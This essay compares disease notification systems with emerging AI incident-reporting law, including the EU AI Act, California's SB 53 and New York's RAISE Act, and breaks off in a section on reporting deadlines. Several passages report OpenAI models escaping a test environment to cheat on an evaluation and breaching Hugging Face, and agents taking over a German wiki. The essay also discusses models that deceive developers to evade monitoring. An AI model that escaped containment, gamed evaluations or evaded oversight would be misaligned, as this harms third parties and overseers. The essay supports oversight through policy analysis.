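# What disease notification systems teach about building AI incident reporting

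## How disease notification works and who must report AI incidents now

In disease notification, doctors and laboratories report cases of certain diseases to public health authorities, usually because the law requires it. These are called notifiable diseases, and in the United States they include measles, plague and hepatitis B. Health departments use the reports to stop outbreaks and to count cases over time. AI incident reporting is a much younger practice with a similar purpose. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though laws and databases define the term differently. Since 2025 the European Union and some American states have begun to require companies that build AI systems to report the worst incidents. The people designing these schemes can draw on a century of measurements from disease reporting, though not all of them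 apply to AI.

According to *Chapter 23* of a surveillance manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, the national disease reporting system began as an archive for documenting trends and offered little to people trying to control a disease. That changed after a vaccine accident in 1955. On 25 April a Chicago hospital admitted an infant with paralytic polio, nine days after the child had received the newly licensed polio vaccine. The next day California reported five more paralysed children, all of whom had received vaccine from the same manufacturer. The Surgeon General asked the company to recall its vaccine on 27 April, and a day later the CDC set up a polio surveillance unit, to which state officers sent cases by telephone or telegraph. Within days the reports showed, with growing certainty, that the problem was limited to one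 manufacturer, and the other companies went on producing vaccine. Without that evidence, in the CDC's account, the United States might have stopped making polio vaccine. An AI regulator facing a run of similar failures would also want to know whether the fault lies with one developer or with all of them.

### One case, from infection to the national count

Suppose a child catches measles on a flight, and the case follows the usual steps in the United States. A week or two later the child has a fever and then a rash, and the parents go to a doctor. They aren't required to, and a case that no doctor sees will probably never be reported.

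When a doctor suspects measles and takes a sample, state law or regulation requires the doctor to report the case to the health department. Because measles is so contagious, the doctor generally reports the suspected case without waiting for the test result. The laboratory that runs the test must also report, so a positive result reaches the health department even if the doctor forgets.

An investigator there takes over, normally at the local level. For measles, CDC says investigators collect the patient's vaccination status, complications, the setting where the infection spread, the laboratory confirmation, whether the infection came from abroad, and genetic information about the virus. The investigator also looks for people the child may have infected, since a warning or a vaccine helps them only if it comes early. Then the investigator compares the findings with the case definition, the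 written criteria for what counts as a case. Measles has had a standard clinical definition since 1979, with grades of suspected, probable and confirmed, and since 1983 the published national figures have included only confirmed cases.

The local department passes the case to the state health department, which notifies the CDC through the National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS). The CDC encourages states to send provisional data before they have finished investigating. The child's case therefore enters the national statistics in two stages, according to CDC's *About Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions Data*. The CDC publishes provisional counts weekly for most diseases. After the year ends, state staff review the cases with the local departments and reconcile them with the data they had already sent. The CDC publishes the final annual figure only after the state's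 chief epidemiologist approves the result.

### A duty that stops at the state line

The last step in that chain is voluntary. State or local law requires doctors and laboratories to report, but no law requires a state to notify the CDC. The list of reportable diseases therefore varies by state, and so does what the CDC receives. CDC's *National Notifiable Diseases Surveillance System (NNDSS)* gives the example of coccidioidomycosis (valley fever), a fungal infection. Some states do not make it reportable, so they have no cases to pass on and can appear blank on a national map even if people there have the disease.

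The voluntary part of the system depends on agreement about which diseases to list. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), the professional body of the state officials who run disease surveillance, reviews the national list with the CDC every year and recommends additions and deletions. Poliovirus infection without paralysis was added in 2007, the drug-resistant yeast *Candida auris* in 2019 and COVID-19 in April 2020. Adding a disease to the national list does not by itself require doctors to report it, because each state still has to put it on its own list. But the officials who choose the diseases are largely the ones who will have to supply the counts, which is probably a large part of why health departments in all 50 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and five territories take part voluntarily.

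Countries also report disease events internationally. The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country in the world, and each names a national focal point, an office that must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that could amount to an international public health emergency. One child with measles would not normally qualify, but a large or unusual outbreak might. Because this notification is a legal duty, the national government of a federal country can be required to tell the WHO about an event that no state was required to report to it. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which puts its participation in this international reporting in doubt.

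### How epidemiologists judge a reporting system

Most notifiable disease reporting is passive surveillance, in which a health department waits for doctors and laboratories to send in reports. In active surveillance, the department's staff contact likely reporters or search hospital and laboratory records for cases themselves. Active surveillance finds more cases but costs more, so departments tend to save it for outbreaks and for diseases they badly want to eliminate.

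Timeliness is the time between two steps in the reporting chain, such as the onset of illness and the arrival of the report. A measure of timeliness needs to state both steps, because two systems with a reported delay of five days may be measuring different intervals. The CDC warns that "date of disease occurrence" can mean the date of symptom onset, diagnosis, laboratory result, report to the health department or notification to the CDC, depending on the disease and the jurisdiction.

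Completeness is the share of reportable events that doctors or laboratories report. Data-field completeness is a separate measure, the share of the form's fields that someone filled in. In 1922 and 1923, researchers periodically canvassed Hagerstown, Maryland, and found 560 cases of measles among 7,424 residents. Physicians had seen 64% of the patients, and the health department had received reports of 40% of those, so about 26% of all cases had reached the authorities, the overall figure given in CDC's manual. Even if physicians had reported every case they saw, the figure would have been only 64%, because the remaining patients never saw a physician. The manual finds little evidence that reporting by physicians has improved greatly since.

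Positive predictive value is the share of submitted reports that are true cases. If a department receives 200 reports of suspected measles and 20 prove to be measles, the value is 10%. A low value may be acceptable when it helps catch a dangerous disease early, but somebody has to investigate the other 180 reports. Positive predictive value tends to fall as completeness rises, because a wider case definition brings in more of the true cases along with more false ones.

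Severe diseases are more likely to be reported than mild ones. According to CDC, clinicians who diagnose plague, rabies or meningococcal disease probably report it, while people with a milder disease such as salmonellosis may never seek care, and a doctor who does diagnose it is less likely to report it. Counts of AI incidents will probably have a similar bias, because deaths and break-ins are more likely to come to light than small, frequent harms.

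### Who has to report AI incidents in December 2026

AI incident reporting is split among several schemes, some of which are legal duties and others public collections of reports. None is as settled as the chain that carries disease reports from doctor to state to CDC.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises | Formally since 2 August 2026; in practice from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
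| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2025; providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California Office of Emergency Services | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State of New York | No; from January 2027 |
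| AI Incident Database | Anyone who wishes to | The database's editors | Voluntary |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Nobody; software gathers news reports | The OECD | No duty |

Each of the four legal duties in the table falls on the company that made the system. In disease notification, a doctor who reports measles did not cause it and loses little by reporting it, and a laboratory with no stake in the doctor's diagnosis sends a second report. An AI developer, by contrast, made the product that did the harm, its staff decide whether the event qualifies for reporting, and its logs hold most of the evidence.

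#### Article 73 and the date on which it starts to bind

The EU scheme for high-risk AI systems is the closest to the disease reporting chain. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or if it is a regulated product under Annex I or a safety component of one. *Article 73* requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. That authority must then notify the European Commission, whether or not it has taken any action itself. In American disease reporting, the equivalent step of passing reports to the central level is voluntary.

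On paper, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It moved the application of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which covers what happens after a system goes on sale, and the Omnibus does not change that chapter's date. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their old dates.

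Article 73 seems to bind almost nobody yet. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which includes Article 6, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk. Even if the high-risk category can exist before the duties attached to it begin, the amended Article 111(2) makes it hard for a regulator to argue that Article 73 already applies. For high-risk systems that went on the market before the Chapter III date, the regulation as a whole applies only if their design changes significantly after that date. Every system on sale today falls into that group, so its provider has no Article 73 duty for it now and will have one later only if it significantly redesigns the system.

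On this reading, Article 73 starts to bind on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. This is an inference from how the provisions fit together, because the Omnibus does not give Article 73 a date of its own, but another reading would be hard to reconcile with Article 111(2). For machinery, the Commission must instead write requirements that reflect Article 73 into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not anyone redesigns them.

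The exemption for older systems could distort the figures for years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if one unit is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A provider that first sold a recruitment tool to private employers in mid-2027 could still be selling it in 2031 with no duty to report a serious incident. Early counts under Article 73 will therefore cover new and redesigned systems rather than all the high-risk AI in use.

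The arrangements for receiving reports are also unfinished. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, updated after the Omnibus appeared, found that only a handful of countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their single points of contact. The Commission had consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not yet published the final version. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to tell the provider about serious incidents. This would inform the provider's report much as a patient's visit informs a doctor's, but the duty is in the postponed part of Chapter III.

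The Omnibus also changed the route for some reports. It gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider is based.

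#### Article 55 and the general-purpose models

General-purpose models underlie products such as chatbots, and the AI Act classes the most capable of them as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025) treated this duty as separate and left it out of its draft guidance on Article 73. The duty also has its own timetable. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus left that date unchanged. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the chapter a year later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026.

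The duty was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Part of the difficulty is which models the law covers. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal analysis of unreleased models, points to the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A model that escapes from a laboratory's own tests may fall under that exclusion. A disease law with the same gap would cover hospital patients but not a virologist infected at work.

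In a later case, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Epidemiologists would call this active surveillance, because the Commission went to the likely reporters and asked. This is reasonable in an outbreak, but it also suggests that passive reporting had not given the Commission a reliable count.

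#### The American states and the White House

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can report to the same office. The state may share reports with the federal government but doesn't have to, just as state health departments report to the CDC voluntarily, but there is no federal equivalent of the CDC for AI incidents. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to report incidents to the state from January 2027, and also calls them critical safety incidents. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers.

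Huxiu describes an Illinois act on AI safety measures under which development as well as release triggers regulation, though deployment still triggers the core disclosure duties in the state laws it discusses. Anyone building a reporting pipeline for Illinois will need to check the statute itself for the starting date and who receives reports. A White House task force demanded disclosure from AI companies in October 2026, but a task force cannot enact a law, so its demand does not replace the state duties.

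The states also have no counterpart to the CSTE, where state officials meet each year to align their lists of what must be reported. California and New York share a term only because one legislature borrowed it from the other. The lack of coordination is a small inconvenience with two or three states, but with twenty, the same kind of incident would be reportable in some states and not in others, as valley fever is now.

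#### The public databases

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the oldest continuous record of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and most submissions rest on news stories. Editors check each submission and group reports about the same event under one incident number. This is passive surveillance with no legal duty to report, so the editors hear of an event only if it interests a journalist or another member of the public.

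The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which doesn't depend on anyone submitting reports. Its software scans news from around the world and picks out articles that appear to describe AI incidents. Epidemiologists use similar tools to spot signs of outbreaks early, alongside notification. In AI, unlike in disease surveillance, the news-based collections came first, and the legal duties to report are arriving years later. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework, so news-based records and legally required reports may one day be comparable.

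## Deciding which events must be reported

Every reporting system needs a reporting threshold, a rule for how severe an event must be, or what kind of event it must be, before someone has to report it. Disease systems usually set the threshold with a fixed list of diseases, each with a case definition. The other method is a short set of questions that officials apply to any worrying event, whether or not its cause is on a list. AI laws have so far used only lists, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to fit a new kind of event to a list.

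### Lists and case definitions

A list works best when a laboratory can confirm the case. *Case definitions for the 4 diseases requiring notification to WHO* defines a suspected case of polio as a child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis (sudden limpness in the limbs), or a person of any age with a paralytic illness that looks like polio. The case becomes notifiable when a laboratory isolates wild poliovirus from the stool of the patient or a close contact. The definition of a suspected case is broad because several other conditions paralyse children, and a stool sample is a cheap way to rule polio out. The definition of a notifiable case leaves almost nothing to judgement, so two officials in different countries with the same laboratory result will reach the same answer without having to decide how serious the case is.

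A list of reportable diseases can't include one that nobody has identified yet. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) describes how this made the previous version of the regulations, last substantially changed in 1969, inadequate. After smallpox was eradicated, those rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not require a government that found a new and deadly respiratory infection to tell the WHO. The WHO began revising them in 1995, but SARS, which was not on the list, spread between countries before the revision was finished.

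### The four questions of Annex 2

The 2005 revision kept a list and added a procedure for events not on it. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, Annex 2 of the regulations, sorts events into three groups. Countries must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. According to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*, a single case of any of these four diseases is enough, whatever the context.

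Officials must always assess events involving cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, Ebola and similar haemorrhagic fevers, and diseases of regional concern such as dengue, but they notify only if the assessment requires it. The remaining group covers any other event that might matter internationally, including one with an unknown cause. In 2024 the WHO's member states amended the wording for this group to specifically mention clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.

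The assessment consists of four questions:

1. Does the event have a serious impact on public health?
2. Is it unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO of the event. Otherwise, it does not notify the WHO yet and reassesses the event when it learns more.

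Suppose several nurses at one hospital develop pneumonia, two die, and the laboratory finds no known cause. The event is unusual, and it is also serious, since the WHO's guidance counts cases among health staff as a sign of high impact. Annex 2 therefore requires the country to notify the WHO before anyone has identified a pathogen, which a list of diseases could not do. The WHO's guidance also allows an event to count as serious when few or no people have fallen ill, provided the risk to public health is significant.

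The regulations also encourage countries to consult the WHO about events that do not meet the criteria, as Baker and Fidler note. An official who is unsure can ask without making a formal notification.

### How consistently officials apply it

Questions that can cover anything leave room for disagreement. Researchers have measured how much, in two quite different ways.

For *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues sent ten invented scenarios to the national offices that handle these notifications. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of 193 offices replied. For the typical scenario, 78% gave the same answer on whether to notify. Median agreement was 80% on the six events that most offices thought notifiable, but only 55%, barely better than chance, on the other four, which included a moderate rise in dengue and the local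 emergence of a bacterium resistant to every antibiotic.

The offices erred towards reporting. A panel of seven experts judged five of the scenarios notifiable, and the median office correctly identified four of them. Of the four scenarios that the panel judged not notifiable, the median office correctly identified only two.

About 64% of the offices also broke the two-yes rule at least once, for instance by answering yes twice and then deciding against notification. This seems to have helped. Haustein and colleagues calculated that following the rule strictly would have made the offices significantly worse at excluding non-notifiable events, without making them significantly better at identifying notifiable ones. The officials apparently used good judgment to correct for a rule that was too loose. An AI developer with the same discretion would be judging its own product, so a regulator can't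 count on the same result.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the instrument on 175 past outbreaks and other disease events. An investigator answered the four questions for each event using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The instrument would have sent the WHO reports of 44 of these events and of 80 of the other 129, so just over a third of the reports would have been about events of international concern.

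Most of the error came from the questions of whether an event was unusual and whether it was serious. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later view in 58% of cases on unusualness and 50% on seriousness, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. This is discouraging for AI reporting laws, because most of them depend on the word "serious."

Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 of the national offices for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, and 95% said the instrument was always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify. The offices found it less relevant outside infectious disease, with 88% calling it fully relevant to smallpox and 45% to chemical contamination. To make it easier to use, 68% wanted more worked scenarios for training and half wanted numerical thresholds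 for particular diseases. Haustein and colleagues found that agreement with the experts was higher among offices that used the instrument more often. Most offices used it less than once a month. AI companies may face reportable events even more rarely, so worked examples would probably matter more for them.

### What a lower threshold costs

Any reporting rule has a sensitivity, the share of serious events it catches, and a specificity, the share of other events it correctly leaves out. Loosening the rule usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. When serious events are rare, even a small loss of specificity produces many reports of events that aren't serious.

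Imagine that a developer's monitoring software screens 100,000 events in a year, and that 50 of them are serious.

| | Loose trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% |
| Serious events reported | 45 | 25 |
| Serious events missed | 5 | 25 |
| False reports | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of reports that are serious | about 4% | 20% |

Even with a specificity of 99%, the loose trigger produces about 1,000 false reports from the 99,950 events that are not serious. Moving from the strict trigger to the loose one catches 20 more serious events but adds some 900 false reports, or 45 for each extra serious event caught. If a first reading of each report takes four hours, the loose trigger needs about 4,200 hours of staff time a year and the strict one 500. Hiring two or three more employees is a modest expense if the 20 events are near-disasters,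 but a receiving office of four people might not manage it.

Annex 2 would do far worse on these numbers. Edelstein and colleagues measured its sensitivity at 96% and its specificity at 38%, so it would catch 48 of the 50 serious events but add about 62,000 false reports. It is usable in practice because national officials apply it to a few events that already look alarming. In the 2012 test, about a quarter of the events were truly of international concern, compared with one in 2,000 here. Edelstein and colleagues considered the low specificity tolerable only while countries sent few notifications. An AI regime that borrowed the four questions would need an earlier filter, such as a developer's security team, to choose which events to assess with them.

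Graded case definitions reduce the trade-off between missing serious events and investigating false ones. Disease systems use them when they accept reports of suspected cases but count only confirmed ones. Suppose an official reads all the reports from the loose trigger, correctly dismisses 95% of the false ones and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the true ones. About 40 serious events and 50 false ones remain for full investigation. The strict trigger would catch fewer serious events and let through more false ones, but with the loose trigger somebody still has to read more than 1,000 reports.

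### What the AI laws make reportable

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the legal research group LawAI notes that the three laws define the term identically. The Illinois law, like New York's, takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The shared definition has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
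- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

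The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, the first category would not require a report. An equivalent rule for diseases would require a laboratory to report a lost vial of smallpox only after somebody fell ill.

The EU definition covers more kinds of harm than California's. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, and so is discrimination that California would not require anyone to report. The phrase "leads to" still means that the harm must have happened.

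The European Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems defines some of the vague terms. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that serious harm to health would include any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay. An "incident" is much broader and could be a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy or a period of downtime. Like a graded case definition, the guidance has a wide category of incidents and a narrow one of serious incidents, but providers have to report only the serious ones.

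For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 uses the same term and requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents. The industry's code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, also covers near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code mentions near misses three times and the AI Act never does. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework or update their model report when near misses warrant it. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office.

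### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

Two OpenAI models carried out the July breach. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the internal evaluation they had escaped from (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). OpenAI itself disclosed the breach, and other companies later found similar breaches.

California officials said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), but LawAI calls the answer "far from clear". Nobody has reported a death or an injury, which rules out two of the harm-based categories, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of the catastrophic one. One could argue that the remaining category, deception, applies because models that escape a test environment have subverted their developer's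 controls, and because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability rather than deceit. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and the law has no measure of a "materially increased" risk. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported that by the end of November no such breakout had clearly met the threshold in any of the state laws.

LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. This is not a legal contradiction, since a duty to report and liability for damage can have different thresholds. But in a surveillance system, the duty to report should normally begin well below the point at which the state goes to court.

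According to Fischer and Presta, the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's notification insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree on two separate points about whether the company had to notify anyone.

One question is whether the act covers the model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as does the act's definition of a general-purpose model. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the German think tank cep, concludes that the exemption applies because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a model is on the market. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world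 conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to a model that leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

The other question is whether the harm was serious. Fischer and Presta argue that the breach may fall outside Article 3(49), since it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. Herbosch and Bastians consider the breach reportable but doubt that the next one will be.

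A break-in at another company could plausibly count as serious harm to property if it cost enough to repair. It seems harder to argue that Article 55 creates a duty to report for a model that its provider never put on the market, unless one treats the escape itself as a real-world test.

OpenAI has also reported an event with even less harm. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that the company had filed a serious incident report about its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. Nothing was stolen, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Hennis notes that the Commission did not say which article the company had filed under. A company under scrutiny may well report more than it must, but a regulator can't rely on that to count incidents.

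The table applies a version of Annex 2 to the breach. No AI regime uses such an instrument, so the wording in the middle column is only one possible way to adapt Annex 2 to AI.

| Annex 2 question | A version for AI | The July 2026 breach |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Did the event cause grave harm, or could it have? | Disputed |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something its developer had not foreseen or had believed it had prevented? | Yes |
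| International spread? | Could the effects reach people or systems outside the developer's control? | Yes, they already had |
| Travel or trade restrictions? | Are others likely to restrict the system or cut off its access? | Possibly |

Two clear yes answers are enough to require a report, so OpenAI would have had to report even if the first and last answers were no. Nobody would have needed to settle how serious the breach was or whether the model was on the market.

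Once several companies have had models break out of tests, a developer could say that such behaviour is no longer unexpected. Haustein and colleagues found the same difficulty with the fully resistant bacterium. Offices disagreed on whether it was unusual, since one could "somewhat cynically" call growing resistance expected, and the whole decision depended on that answer. An AI version of the question would work better if it were about whether a safeguard failed rather than whether the event was surprising, because a safeguard failure would still count even if similar failures had happened many times before.

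### Near misses and models still in testing

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that reporting laws cover near misses as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes independent investigations and a trial of safe harbour for companies that report early.

Much of the argument rests on how people learned of the recent incidents. GovAI notes that the public heard about them from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that the agents had breached and the AI firms' own announcements, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. A surveillance system is not working if the people running it learn of the most important events from the news. The danger also first appears while developers are running their most capable models internally, before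 anyone else can use them, and a law that applies only from release leaves out that period. Harm on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic category should be extremely rare, so a regulator who waited for it would have almost nothing to learn from until the worst had happened. Near misses are far more common and come from many of the same failures.

Whether the Hugging Face breach was a near miss depends on the harm being considered. It was a real intrusion for the company, but an informative near miss when measured against 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) avoids having to make this distinction by defining an incident to include both events that caused harm and events that could have. The paper also notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

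In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked for a version of this change itself. It called on California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and to adopt stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

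Because that definition includes the word "could", it would cover near misses. But the conduct has to threaten confidential information belonging to somebody else. A model that sabotaged its developer's own monitoring, or took over an outside computer that held nothing confidential, would seem to fall outside the definition. An expert whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed suggested that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same controls. Even if so, the proposal would cover events that the present law does not.

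Adding training and evaluation to SB 53 would achieve little if the harm requirements stayed. The law already covers more than released products, since the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident was associated with internal use of a model. The breach fell below the threshold mainly because reporting requires death, injury or enormous damage. In the EU, both the exemption for testing and the list of harms need attention, because a provider could cite either as a reason not to report.

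The main objection, and a serious one, is that near-miss reports would swamp the office that receives them. Evaluators deliberately push models to misbehave, and a developer that runs automated tests around the clock could quickly reach the 100,000 events of the earlier example. If every attempt to get round a restriction counted as a near miss, most reports would be noise, and the office might overlook the one that mattered. Monitoring software does not solve this by itself. Commenting on the breach, cep's Anselm Küsters distinguishes between finding the warning signs in one case afterwards and raising a reliable alert while a model is running. He says that nobody has yet dealt with the base rate, meaning how rare real incidents are among everything such software screens.

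The objection defeats the case for reporting every near miss, but it is much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require a report when a model's actions reach systems or people outside the test, or when a safeguard that the developer was relying on fails. It could exempt misbehaviour that the test was built to provoke and that stayed inside the test. SB 53 already has a similar exclusion in its deception category. Such a law would have required a report of the Hugging Face breach, while ordinary test failures would have stayed in the developer's own records.

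Developers could log events that fall below the threshold and send the regulator a periodic summary, much as the code of practice already has them track near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Annex 2's option of consulting the WHO on doubtful events is a voluntary channel that takes little effort to run. California still has to decide how its office will sort the reports it receives. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The sorting and the threshold need to be designed together, because an office that can dismiss a false report in ten minutes can handle a much lower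 threshold than one that needs a day.

### No laboratory test for cause

The comparison with disease is weakest on confirmation, because most AI incidents have no cheap and fairly objective test to confirm them. Disease systems can define a suspected case loosely because they have such a test. When a child has sudden paralysis, for example, a laboratory can check the stool for wild poliovirus, and the result does not depend on what the doctor believes or the hospital would prefer.

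Under the draft EU guidance, confirming an AI incident requires a judgment about causation. DLA Piper explains that an AI system directly causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the system. Indirect causes also count. In one of the guidance's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician then makes a wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. To confirm that case, somebody has to decide whether the physician would have made the same mistake without the system. Testing a sample can't settle that, and running the system again may not help either, since many models give different outputs to the same input and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. The guidance also excludes harm from uses that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, and honest people will disagree about which uses those are.

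Some AI incidents are easier to trace to an AI system than others. In the Hugging Face breach, both companies had records of what happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. Intrusions in general leave traces that investigators can follow, while a biased refusal of credit or a bad piece of medical advice may leave nothing that distinguishes it from an ordinary human error. GovAI's proposals for more reliable attribution of actions to particular agents, and for rules on which data developers must preserve, would make more incidents easier to trace. Good logs are the closest AI equivalent to a laboratory sample, but they usually belong to the company under suspicion.

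If reporting required proof of cause, the decision to report would depend on the developer's own investigation, however long it took. Article 73 reduces this problem by accepting a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. A definition for AI incidents could use the grades from disease notification but base them on different evidence. An incident would be suspected if serious harm followed the use of an AI system, probable if the logs showed that the system's output contributed, and confirmed if someone other than the developer had examined the evidence and agreed. The duty to report would begin at suspected. Many reports would never get beyond probable, so published counts would have to show the grades separately to keep readers from mistaking cautious reporting for a rise in confirmed incidents.

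## Setting deadlines and measuring delay

A law that defines a reportable event must also set a time limit for reporting it. Studies of disease reporting have repeatedly found that doctors and laboratories can meet the legal limit and still report too late to stop an outbreak, because the deadline usually covers only one of many steps and most of the delay tends to come before it.

### From the first symptom to the national office

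*Timeliness of notification systems for infectious diseases* (Swaan, van den Broek and colleagues, 2018) divides the total delay into intervals, most named after whoever causes them. The right-hand column below gives rough equivalents for an AI incident.

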